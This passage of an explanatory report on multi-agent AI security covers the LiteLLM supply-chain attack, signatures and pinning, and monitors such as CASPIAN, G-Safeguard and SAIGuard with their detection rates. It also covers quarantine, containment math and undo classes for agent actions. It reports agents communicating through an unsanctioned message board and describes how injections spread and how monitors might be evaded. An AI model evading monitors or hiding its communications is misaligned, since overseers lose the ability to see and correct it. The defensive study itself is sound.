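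The attacker used the token to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository. This change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

A release normally also needed approval from an account that worked only on one device in the office. At the start of that week, the company had relaxed the rule to ship bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started one with a stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably didn't decide the outcome. But the change shows how a routine change of permissions can invalidate a security argument, in this case any argument that relied on the office device.

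| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Publishing token, taken through a malicious scanner | Master key to the agent platform, exposed in May |
| Missing control | Short-lived publishing credentials | Revocation of the exposed key; a GitHub token with narrow rights |
| From release to first report or awareness | 1 hour 19 minutes | Just under 1 hour 20 minutes |
| From release to removal from PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
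| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz for the October download count. The discovery times cover only the malicious releases. The attacker had been inside the agent platform for 11 days by the time anyone noticed the October release. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the release within six minutes. If so, most of the delay was in reaching people who could remove it. Jensen and Wang say the Docker images stayed up longer than the PyPI package because the company had to wake the staff with access to the registry.

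LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens, but this couldn't protect its users' credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin notes, though, that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Help Net Security reports that the attacker also deleted records of the release process, which left investigators with less evidence.

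### What a signature establishes

Companies often combine several controls on the tools and packages they install. Each supports a narrower claim than "this is safe".

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A particular key or release pipeline produced this file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether an attacker controlled the pipeline |
| Pinned version with a hash | This file is identical to one the company chose earlier | Whether the chosen file was safe |
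| Review | Someone examined a particular version and found no problem | Later versions, and anything the reviewer didn't examine |
| Allowlist | Someone approved this tool or supplier | What it does after approval |

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the October release, so the release carried LiteLLM's signature, which correctly showed where the file came from. In November, LiteLLM adopted a signing method that needs no stored key. This leaves attackers one less secret to steal, but an attacker who took control of the pipeline could still obtain a valid signature.

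A review of the public source code wouldn't have found the malware either. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the official source for version 1.107.0 was clean because the attacker had built the release from a copy elsewhere. But the build record for the Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A customer whose software accepted only images built from the genuine repository could have rejected this one, even though its signature was valid.

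Pinning protects a company from a malicious update until the company chooses to update. PyPI warns that a secure lock file must contain a hash of each package, not just its version number. It also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. But a cooldown works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it can delay urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them.

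A company can't pin the version of a tool that runs on someone else's server. It can pin the software that connects to a translation service, for example, but the service's owner can change the service at any time.

Even a genuine, unaltered tool can return hostile data. The office assistant's inbox tool could pass every check in the table and still deliver the supplier's email exactly as the attacker wrote it, because the checks cover who made the tool, not who wrote the text it retrieves. To track who wrote the text, the company needs labels on the data, such as those in FIDES.

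### Tests with a fixed cast

Few experiments test how defences perform when agents join or leave a system. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluating the security of multi-agent systems and found that 42 keep the same agents throughout. The other two let the system create a limited number of new agents, all under one administrator.

These tests begin after someone has decided which agents belong to the system and how far to trust them. They provide little evidence on how a stranger's agent is admitted, how trust in it should change, or whether the system can fully withdraw its access. Hardly anyone has run such tests on open systems, so the lack of results doesn't show that those systems fail. FIDES's clean record on AgentDojo also comes from workplaces with fixed sets of tools.

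Yu and colleagues fill part of the gap with an experiment that shows what one hostile registration can do. However, they alter the description before the task starts, and no agent joins or leaves during it. Yang and colleagues call for tests that follow each independently managed agent from discovery and admission to removal.

### The case for a closed set

A company can avoid relying on a security proof that no longer applies by fixing its list of tools, agents and permissions, and making a new security argument for the whole system whenever it adds to that list. This is practical when the work is predictable, as with an assistant that only files invoices.

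A smaller system also depends on fewer suppliers. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it had never used the Mistral package and instead contacted Mistral's service directly. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that after the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan recommended small custom-built programs over sprawling chains of dependencies. But custom code has its own bugs, and fewer outsiders examine it.

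An assistant with a closed set of tools can't do a job for which it has no tool. Yu and colleagues note that ready-made systems cover common tasks but often lack an organisation's own services and specialist abilities, so users register new agents. If an employee needs to translate a contract today and approval takes a week, the employee may paste the contract into a public website, where none of the assistant's checks apply. Benchmarks with fixed membership can't measure this loss of usefulness, because they don't compare a system that may add a tool with one that may not.

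A less restrictive policy would admit new tools but treat each one as an outsider until someone has reviewed it. The rule protecting the customer list would name the tools that may receive it and refuse all others, including future ones. The translation tool could then work on a public web page from its first day without having access to the list. This closure argument still holds when a tool is added because it doesn't depend on knowing every tool. It does require every data transfer to pass through the software that enforces the rule. A local MCP server might bypass that software because it runs on the company's own machine and, unless the company isolates it, may be able to read files and open network connections without any agent calling it.

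The enforcing software also depends on packages. If its Python environment had contained LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malware would have run whenever Python started, even if the software never used LiteLLM. The set of packages is harder to close than the list of tools, because packages need security updates. LiteLLM's maintainers warn that publishing a fix can show attackers how to exploit anyone who hasn't installed it, so a company that freezes its packages to keep out a malicious release may remain exposed to an attack that the next release would have prevented.

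## Can a compromise be detected and contained in time?

A company that keeps adding tools and updating packages can't be sure it has closed every route to the customer list, so it can also monitor the office assistant as it runs and try to stop any attack that gets past the preventive checks. This protects the list only if the company acts before the list is sent outside its systems.

Let $t_0$ be the moment when the attacker's text first influences an agent, and $t_h$ the moment of the first effect that nobody can reverse. The company contains the attack in time if

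$$d + r + s < t_h - t_0,$$

where $d$ is the time needed to detect the compromise, $r$ the time to decide what to do, and $s$ the time for that decision to take effect.

The supplier's email can get the list sent in only three steps, perhaps within a minute. The false note about the supplier gives the monitor three months to detect it, but the monitor must either pick the note out from many genuine ones or catch the assistant acting on it. Detection may also be the shortest of the three delays, as it reportedly was in the October attack on LiteLLM.

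The company can gain time to detect and contain a compromise by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes while a monitor checks it, but this also delays every legitimate email by ten minutes.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor is software that examines the agents' activity as it happens and raises an alarm or intervenes. The input filters described earlier are monitors that examine one message at a time. They can catch a crude injection, but the supplier's request looks like ordinary office work.

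A monitor that sees only one agent's history could notice that the mailer has never sent the customer list before, but not that the address came from a stranger. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly argues that agents trying to protect themselves can't detect collusion among the others, because each has access only to its own part of the conversation. A monitor with the message graph, which records who sent what to whom, could connect the mailer's order to the reader's report. It would still miss the false note, because the note influences agents through shared memory. A full trace also includes memory operations, tool calls and code execution.

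*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) compared how well monitors with these different views detect attacks that spread between agents. The table gives the results on the AutoGen framework, with each monitor set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless cases. A judge is a language model that receives part of the record and decides whether an attack is under way.

| What the monitor examines | Type of monitor | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
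|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Judge | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| The last ten turns | Judge | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| The full trace, after the run | Judge | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| The message graph | Three graph detectors | 61.6 to 64.5% | 48.2 to 52.1% |
| Messages, memory, tools and execution | CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The judge with the full trace detects more than the other judges, but only after the run is over, so it is more useful for investigating a compromise than for stopping an email. The table can't fully separate the effect of a wider view from that of a better method, and CASPIAN's own developers ran the comparison. Their experiment with CASPIAN alone tests the effect of a wider view more cleanly. Across all the frameworks, restricting CASPIAN to messages cut its detection rate from 79.0% to 61.2%.

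Yang and colleagues point out two drawbacks of monitoring the whole system. The monitor may have to rely on coarser logs than one that watches a few agents closely, and central oversight concentrates sensitive data and control in one place. For example, a monitor that stores every trace from the office assistant will eventually store the customer list too, which gives an attacker another place to steal it from.

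Logs also cover only the channels the operator knows about. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### A detector built on the message graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for agents that discuss a task over several rounds. After each round, the detector builds a graph with agents as points and their messages as arrows. A text-embedding model converts what each agent has said, and the messages along each arrow, into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.

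A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away. The network then gives each agent a probability of being under attack. If that probability is too high, G-Safeguard deletes the agent's outgoing arrows, so no other agent receives its messages in the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, some of which they had told to mislead the others. They then tested it with other models and other arrangements of agents. Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behave wrongly, not the share of attacks that succeed. A rate of 30% means that three in ten agents gave bad answers or followed the attacker.

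| Attack, model and arrangement | At the start, no defence | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading quiz answers, GPT-4o-mini, chain | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
| Hostile tool results, GPT-4o-mini, chain | 3.07% | 36.54% | 2.96% |
| Hostile tool results, Llama 3.1 70B, chain | 50.00% | 69.61% | 60.77% |
| Hostile tool results, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 5.83% | 20.83% | 29.16% |
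| Poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V3, star | 8.78% | 42.96% | 12.28% |

In most rows, G-Safeguard keeps the rate near its starting level, as a defence that blocks further spread should. The second row also shows how much conversation can help an attacker. The researchers chose tool attacks that had failed against GPT-4o-mini, yet without a defence, more than a third of the agents were following the attacker after three rounds.

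With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard on than off in all four arrangements tested. A company therefore can't assume that a detector trained on one model's conversations will help with another's. Group size was less of a problem. The detector was trained on groups of eight agents, and in a group of 65 it held the attack success rate to 11.54%, compared with 50.77% without it.

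Other teams have since compared G-Safeguard with their own systems and also found that it gives partial protection. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it against *PropGuard*, their method for tracing an attack and repairing its effects. In a chain of agents, G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate on one set of quiz questions from 52.0% to 26.7%. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted G-Safeguard to a recommendation system and found less contamination among the agents representing users.

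G-Safeguard would probably act too late to protect the customer list. It examines the agents at the end of a round, and by then the mailer may have sent the email. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised when the detector identifies an attacker. This delay matters less in a debate, where the harm is a wrong final answer and later rounds can still correct it. The attackers in their main experiments also don't revise their messages to evade the detector, so the results don't show whether it would withstand the kind of search that defeated the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

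### Following influence through memory and tools

CASPIAN looks for a change in how agents affect one another, whatever their messages contain. After each turn, it estimates how well agent $i$'s activity predicts agent $j$'s behaviour, beyond what $j$'s own past already predicts:

$$a_{ij}^{(c)}(t) = I\bigl(u_{ij}^{(c)}(t)\,;\,v_{ij}^{(c)}(t)\,\big|\,h_j^{(c)}(t-1)\bigr).$$

Here $u$ is what $i$ did, $v$ is what $j$ did, and $h$ is the history of $j$. $I$ is the information that $u$ gives about $v$ once $h$ is known. CASPIAN calculates it separately for each channel $c$, which can be messages, memory, tools or execution. Venkatesh and colleagues call the result causal influence, but they define it by how much $u$ helps predict $v$, so two agents that read the same document might appear to influence each other.

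CASPIAN combines the channels into one matrix of influence between agents and calculates its two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. These measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It raises a provisional alarm when $\lambda_1$ and the total $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ both grow while the gap

$$g = 1-\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

shrinks. A burst of ordinary teamwork can increase the total. Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a shrinking gap as a sign that separate patterns of influence have begun to reinforce each other.

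Suppose $\lambda_1$ rises from 2 to 3 and $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The total grows from 2.5 to 4.5 and the gap $g$ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so CASPIAN raises a provisional alarm. It confirms the alarm at once if a path of strong links connects the agents involved and the pattern has either changed abruptly or spread across channels. Otherwise it waits $\lceil 1/g\rceil$ turns, which is two in this example, and confirms the alarm if the warning signs hold for at least half of those turns.

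As published, the test for an abrupt change filters out no provisional alarms. It checks whether the relative rise in $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ exceeds the absolute rise, and any rise passes if the ratio starts below 1, as it normally does. In the example, the ratio doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, a relative rise of 1 and an absolute rise of 0.25. Venkatesh and colleagues nevertheless report that the test improved detection, which suggests that their program differs from the formula.

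Over 727 scenarios, each run in four frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, and 74.3% within five turns of the injection. With a fixed wait of ten turns for confirmation, early detection fell to 65.4%. An alarm on the fifth turn counts as early in this test, but it would come too late for the office assistant, because the attack in the supplier's email takes only three turns.

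To contain an attack, the company also has to know which agent to stop. In the best setting, CASPIAN identified the agent where the attack began in 86.0% of cases. It identified all three of that agent, the main relay and the main amplifier in 50.9% of cases at best and 32.6% at worst.

CASPIAN needs complete logs, and Venkatesh and colleagues leave the study of attackers who try to evade it to future work. Evading it might not require anything clever, because an attack made up of one report, one order and one email may not cause the growing, self-reinforcing influence that CASPIAN is designed to detect.

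### Checking a message before delivery

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAIGuard* that identifying the responsible agent after a leak doesn't recover the data. Their system examines each message before the recipient reads it.

SAIGuard represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a list of numbers and adds a message to its recipient's list. A small graph neural network estimates how the change would spread to the other agents, without running their language models. A second network, trained only on harmless runs, then reconstructs the predicted state of each agent and of the whole system. It reconstructs unfamiliar states less accurately, so a large error suggests an attack.

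The threshold depends on the errors in harmless runs. If $m$ is their median and MAD is the median distance from $m$, then

$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}.$$

SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the system or for any single agent exceeds its threshold. It blocks hostile messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again, so the sender can keep working.

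Across four kinds of attack, SAIGuard reduced the average success rate from 34.62% to 5.37%, compared with 17.36% for G-Safeguard in the same tests. Most of its advantage came from poisoned memory, where attacks succeeded 3.36% of the time against SAIGuard and 39.65% against G-Safeguard. On prompt injection the two were close, at 8.49% and 9.38%, and G-Safeguard did better when the agents were arranged in a star, as they are in the office assistant.

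The timing suits irreversible actions much better than a check at the end of a round. But Shi and colleagues took their hostile texts from existing datasets, and SAIGuard detects messages whose predicted effects are unusual. A supplier's request for a file, worded like genuine requests, might have an ordinary predicted effect until the mailer attaches the customer list.

### A thousand false alarms

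Suppose the company's agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are hostile. A monitor detects 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.01\times 99{,}990}\approx 0.0094.$$

The monitor produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If an employee needs five minutes for each alert, checking one day's alerts takes 84 hours. The backlog lengthens $r$, the time to decide, so the company can still act hours too late even if the monitor responds in milliseconds.

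Published precision figures can hide this problem, because attacks make up a far larger share of test messages than of ordinary traffic. In its poisoned-memory test, SAIGuard caught 99.01% of the hostile messages, and 98.36% of its alerts were correct. The set-up had eight agents and three attack instances. If three in eight of the test messages were hostile, SAIGuard flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and only 10 hostile messages in 100,000, about 1% of a monitor's alerts would be correct.

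Because SAIGuard uses several thresholds, it could raise more false alarms in larger systems. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the thresholds for eight agents and one system score would together flag about 1.2% of harmless messages. With 80 agents, they would flag about 10%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true increase may be smaller, but a company should measure false alarms again whenever it adds agents.

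For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one harmless message in 10,000. It may be easier to monitor fewer messages. Suppose 500 of the day's messages lead directly to a privileged action, and these include all 10 hostile ones. If the monitor checked only those 500, it would raise about five false alarms and catch nine or ten attacks, so roughly two-thirds of its alerts would be real. Alternatively, the company could keep monitoring every message and pass each alert to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the remaining alerts would be real, but two language models reading the same text may well make the same mistakes.

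How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Asking an agent to rewrite 1,000 messages a day takes some computing time, but shutting down the orchestrator that often would leave the company without an assistant.

### Four ways to contain an agent

The company can respond to an alert in several ways, some more disruptive than others.

| Measure | Example in the office assistant | What remains possible |
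|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The coder can read at most 100 customer records an hour | Theft of the first 100 records |
| Suspending authority | The mailer can write drafts but can't send them | Uploads by the coder |
| Cutting links | The reader's messages no longer reach the orchestrator | Harm through the reader's own tools and through notes it has already written |
| Quarantine | The reader receives no tasks and can't send messages, write memory or use tools | Harm by agents that it has already influenced |

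Rate limits slow an attack even before anyone detects it. If the coder can copy only 100 records an hour, it would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, to copy a customer list of 50,000 records. That gives even a slow monitor time to react. The limit doesn't help if the mailer can attach the complete file to one email.

G-Safeguard deletes a flagged agent's outgoing links to other agents, which stops it from misleading them but doesn't protect the outside world. For example, a compromised email agent could still send email. Suspending its permission to send would protect the mailing list directly and let the agent continue drafting replies.

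*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting the state of agents, separates an alert from the decision to quarantine. A monitor first marks the agent as under review and gives a short reason, such as suspected prompt injection. A coordinator compares the alert with reports from other monitors and with the agent's recent activity, then either quarantines the agent or returns it to normal. A quarantined agent loses its turn to speak, orchestrators stop sending it tasks, and the operator may also revoke the credential it uses to report its status. The alert never contains the suspicious text, so it cannot pass an injection on to the coordinator.

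This two-stage process reduces the damage from false alarms, but it adds to $r$. To keep a compromised mailer from emailing outsiders during the review, the company could suspend its external email as soon as the review begins and decide on full quarantine later. A false alarm would then delay some messages.

Shi and colleagues argue that isolating an agent can do considerable harm if other agents depend on it. In their tests, agents under attack completed 79.5% of tasks correctly with G-Safeguard, which isolates agents, and 89.8% with SAIGuard. They completed only 63.8% with no defence, so isolation still did more good than harm during an attack. These figures don't measure the harm from isolating healthy agents on the many days without an attack.

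Attackers can also exploit quarantine. Someone who can't make the orchestrator leak data may be able to make it look compromised, so that the company's own software shuts down the assistant. Quarantine can also isolate the wrong agent. In the robot experiment, isolating Bob would have left the hostile notice in Alice's observations.

### When an infection dies out

Containment is hardest when hostile text copies itself from agent to agent. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) showed how a single malicious image could spread through a very large simulated population of agents that can read images. A simple model of such populations shows how fast a defence has to work.

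Suppose that in each round the agents form random pairs, with one sending a message and the other receiving it. An infected sender infects a clean receiver with probability $\beta$. Each infected agent recovers with probability $\gamma$ per round, because the text drops out of its memory or a monitor removes it. If $p_t$ is the share of infected agents, an infected sender meets a clean receiver in $p_t(1-p_t)$ of the pairs. There are half as many pairs as agents, so

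$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\,p_t(1-p_t) - \gamma p_t .$$

When few agents carry the text, each round multiplies their number by about $1+\beta/2-\gamma$. The infection dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Otherwise, it spreads and settles at a share of $1-2\gamma/\beta$ of the agents.

If one of 1,000 agents is infected, with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.1$, about 14 agents carry the text after ten rounds and about 400 after 25, and the number eventually settles at 750. A monitor that cleaned 45% of the infected agents every round would push the infection below the threshold, and the number of infected agents would then shrink by about 5% per round.

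Imperfect detection can therefore stop an epidemic, a more hopeful conclusion than the one for a single leak. In the simulated town in *Prompt Infection*, the hostile text either took over or soon disappeared, which appears to show both sides of the threshold.

But an infection that dies out can still do harm on the way. With the 45% cleaning rate, one infected agent leads on average to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma-\beta/2}=\frac{1}{0.45-0.4}=20$$

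rounds of compromise, added up over all the agents affected. Any of those rounds could involve an agent with access to the customer list. The model also assumes random meetings in a large population, whereas the office assistant has five agents with fixed roles. If the hostile text reaches the orchestrator, it is already one step from every dangerous tool. And if a copy stays in shared memory, agents can catch it again after the monitor has cleaned them.

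### Suspicious agents cooperate less

A company can also lower $\beta$ by making agents more suspicious of one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. After two ordinary messages, the attacker sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. The attacker never sent this instruction directly to the agent controlling the laboratory robot, so the attack had to spread between agents.

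Two of the defences added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other two, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a malicious message. In the passive versions, the agent only refuses the malicious instruction. In the active versions, it also tries to stop the instruction from spreading, for example by warning other agents.

| Defence | Runs that ended without an explosion |
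|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90% |

Each row covers 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models from 2024. That is enough to suggest the better defences helped, but the differences between the last three could easily be chance. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o-mini, only half of the undefended runs avoided an explosion. The passive vaccine made no difference, while the active one raised the figure to 86.1%.

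To test whether the defences also made agents less cooperative, the researchers took 30 agents from ordinary runs and gave them unusual but harmless instructions, with and without the defences. The defences tended to make agents less willing to comply, but only with some of the models. The test didn't measure how much work a team completes, so it doesn't show how much slower a protected laboratory would be. However, a security test alone would miss the drop in cooperation. In the office assistant, a more suspicious orchestrator might refuse both the supplier's false request and a genuine customer with an unusual problem.

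Another weakness of active defences is that they require agents to take each other's warnings seriously. In one of the laboratory runs, the malicious instruction was disguised as a warning that terrorists had taken over the facility. Agents that have learned to pass on warnings may pass on a false one like this too. A warning from a separate monitor, sent through a channel that agents can't write to, would be harder to forge.

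### Can the agents vote?

Instead of finding the compromised agent, a system could try to outvote it. Computer scientists have long studied this as the problem of Byzantine faults, in which a faulty component may behave arbitrarily and give different answers to different colleagues. In the classical setting, $n$ components can agree despite $f$ faulty ones only if

$$f < \frac{n}{3}.$$

Because $f$ components may never reply, the others must be able to decide after hearing from $n-f$. Up to $f$ of those replies may be false, so the honest replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if $n-2f>f$, which gives $n>3f$.

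Seven agents can therefore tolerate two compromised members. In Yang and colleagues' example, three of the seven are malicious, so the guarantee no longer applies. The attackers don't always win, though, because the four honest agents still have a majority if ordinary software collects one vote from each agent and counts them correctly. The stricter bound matters when the agents must reach agreement by exchanging messages with each other.

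Both rules assume a limit on the number of compromised agents, but neither enforces it. Suppose a hostile email has a 10% chance of misleading each of seven agents. If the agents fail independently, three or more are misled in only 2.6% of cases. If all seven use the same model and read the same text, they may all fail together in 10% of cases, and adding another seven copies wouldn't help. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), the developers of GUARDIAN, a graph detector, similarly object that voting overlooks the dependencies between agents.

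Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, since an injection tuned to one model may fail on another. But it doesn't help when the agents share a false source. If the reader reports that a long-standing supplier needs the customer list, five different models could each reasonably vote to send it. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the evidence when agents share a model, a context or a source, and that compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless.

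A vote also protects only the actions that depend on it. If the mailer has a password that lets it send email alone, it can ignore the vote. To prevent this, the mail server would have to refuse to send the customer list until it had received enough approvals, which makes the vote another exit check. Approvals from unrelated sources then protect better than extra copies of an agent. For example, the server could require both a matching entry in an address book that no agent can edit and approval from the employee responsible for the supplier.

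## Which actions can be undone?

If the supplier's email gets past every filter, monitor and vote, the damage depends on what the agents then do. The company can delete a false note from shared memory but can't recall an email sent to a stranger. If it works out in advance which actions it could reverse, it can let agents take those on their own and concentrate its checks on the rest.

| What the company can do afterwards | When this applies | Example in the office assistant |
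|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier state exactly | The company saved that state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | The note keeper overwrites a note that has a saved version |
| Offset the action | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | The coder rents a server by mistake, then cancels it for a fee |
| Reverse it for a limited time | The undo stops working after a deadline or some later event | The coder deletes a file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days |
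| Nothing that removes the effect | The effect has left the company's control, or no copy remains | The mailer sends the customer list to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose similar classes that software can look up before it runs a tool call. R0 covers calls that change nothing, R1 covers changes the agent can restore exactly, and R2 covers changes that another action can offset with a known and limited amount of effort. R3 covers changes that take a person, an outside process or effort with no fixed limit to reverse, along with changes to passwords, access rights and availability. R4 covers irreversible actions and any call the software doesn't recognise.

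Under the suggested policy, an agent takes R0 actions alone and reports R1 actions afterwards. It asks before an R2 action unless it has a pre-approved budget, always asks before an R3 action, and never takes an R4 action on its own authority. Time limits are an optional entry in this scheme, but *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives them a separate tier. An action in that tier counts as reversible only while a stated condition holds, for example until a free-cancellation deadline passes.

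### The same action in different circumstances

Actions taken with the same tool can fall into different classes. The coder can restore a file it deleted if there is a backup, but nobody can restore the file if that was the only copy. The agent also needs the authority to restore what it changed. If only the IT department can open the backup, the deletion doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's definition of R1, because the agent would need someone else's help to undo it.

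In one test of some common undo procedures, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and software then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit returned the file to exactly its earlier state, but this erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line.

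Other undo procedures failed in less obvious ways. The draft labels put a Git commit, which saves a version of code, in class R1, but the documented undo procedure lost the record of an unfinished merge. When the testers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

Preparation can also make an action easier to undo. A general database update is labeled irreversible, but the testers could reverse one when they had saved the old values. All these tests used a few hand-picked cases, so they show that an undo can fail but not how often.

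### Testing the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They judged that 333 change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original labels and 67 were stricter. The two sets differed most on exact restoration. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools originally labelled R1 (exactly restorable). Neither set is independent, so comparing them can't show which is right, but the disagreement is a reason to test any claim that an agent can restore something exactly.

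The researchers also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and on a benchmark of customer service tasks. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of these to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval before changes would have paused that action in 18 of the 29 runs, while the new gate would have paused it in all 29.

The 11 extra cases all came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read data. The office assistant's reader could leak names through a web address in the same way. The gate needed 1,904 approvals over 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simple rule, but both rules require approval often. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the gate without an approval request, so about 85% would have needed someone's attention.

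### Why a company can't recall disclosed data

If an attacker gets the coder to delete the customer list, the company can restore it from a backup and may lose only an afternoon's work. A backup can't help if the attacker gets the mailer to send the list to a stranger, because the harm comes from what the stranger now knows. Waghmare and Sufi let a company move some actions, but not disclosure, into a lower class if it has prepared a way to undo them.

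A company can sometimes make disclosed information less useful. If the coder leaks a password, the company can rotate it, which means replacing it and disabling the old one. This prevents future logins with the leaked password, but it doesn't undo anything the attacker has already done or retrieve files the attacker has copied. The attacker may act within hours, as the one behind the October release of LiteLLM did. A leaked customer list is harder to deal with, because the company can't replace its customers' names and addresses.

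A company can often recover from altered data or lost service, but not always. If the attacker changes the account number on an invoice and a customer pays it, correcting the invoice doesn't return the money. Recovery becomes difficult once the effects reach beyond the systems the company controls, as they always do when data is disclosed to an outsider.

### Undoing a task step by step

Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to run as a single all-or-nothing transaction. A saga splits the job into steps $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and pairs each step with a compensating step $C_i$. If the job fails after $k$ steps, the system runs

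$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1 .$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to plans carried out by several agents. If agents have booked a flight, a hotel and a car before the plan fails, they cancel the car, then the hotel, then the flight. This may not fully restore the starting point, since the hotel may keep a fee. An agent that has already emailed the traveller a confirmation can't unsend it, but can send a correction.

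Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, aim for exact restoration instead. Their agents repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempt, the repair agent records the state of the service, and it may then run up to 20 commands. It measures the severity of the fault before and after as

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service agreements, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and each $w$ a weight. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them with ones that do. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

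With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had a single attempt. The version with undo averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 73 seconds and $0.16 for a single attempt. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight of the 18 it took advantage of faults that disappeared on a restart, which real faults may not do.

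Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that a repair attempt never leaves severity higher than it started, as long as every undo is perfect and only one agent changes the service at a time. They acknowledge that a perfect undo isn't always practical, particularly when outside systems are involved. The severity measure can also miss security harms. Uploading a customer list may not trigger an alert or damage a machine, so a system that judged its actions by this measure could accept the upload as harmless.

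### Holding irreversible actions until the end

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work through a task but delays the actions it can't take back. Reversible actions run at once, with a compensating action ready. Some local changes wait in a staging area. Emails and other irreversible actions wait at a gate, and the agent receives a message that they are queued.

When the task's steps are complete, Atomix waits until earlier work on the same data has finished, then checks whether anyone has changed what the agent read. If nobody has, it releases the waiting actions. If someone has, or if a step has failed, it drops the waiting actions and compensates for the actions that have already run. The wait and the check prevent two agents from, for example, cancelling an order and changing its delivery address at the same time.

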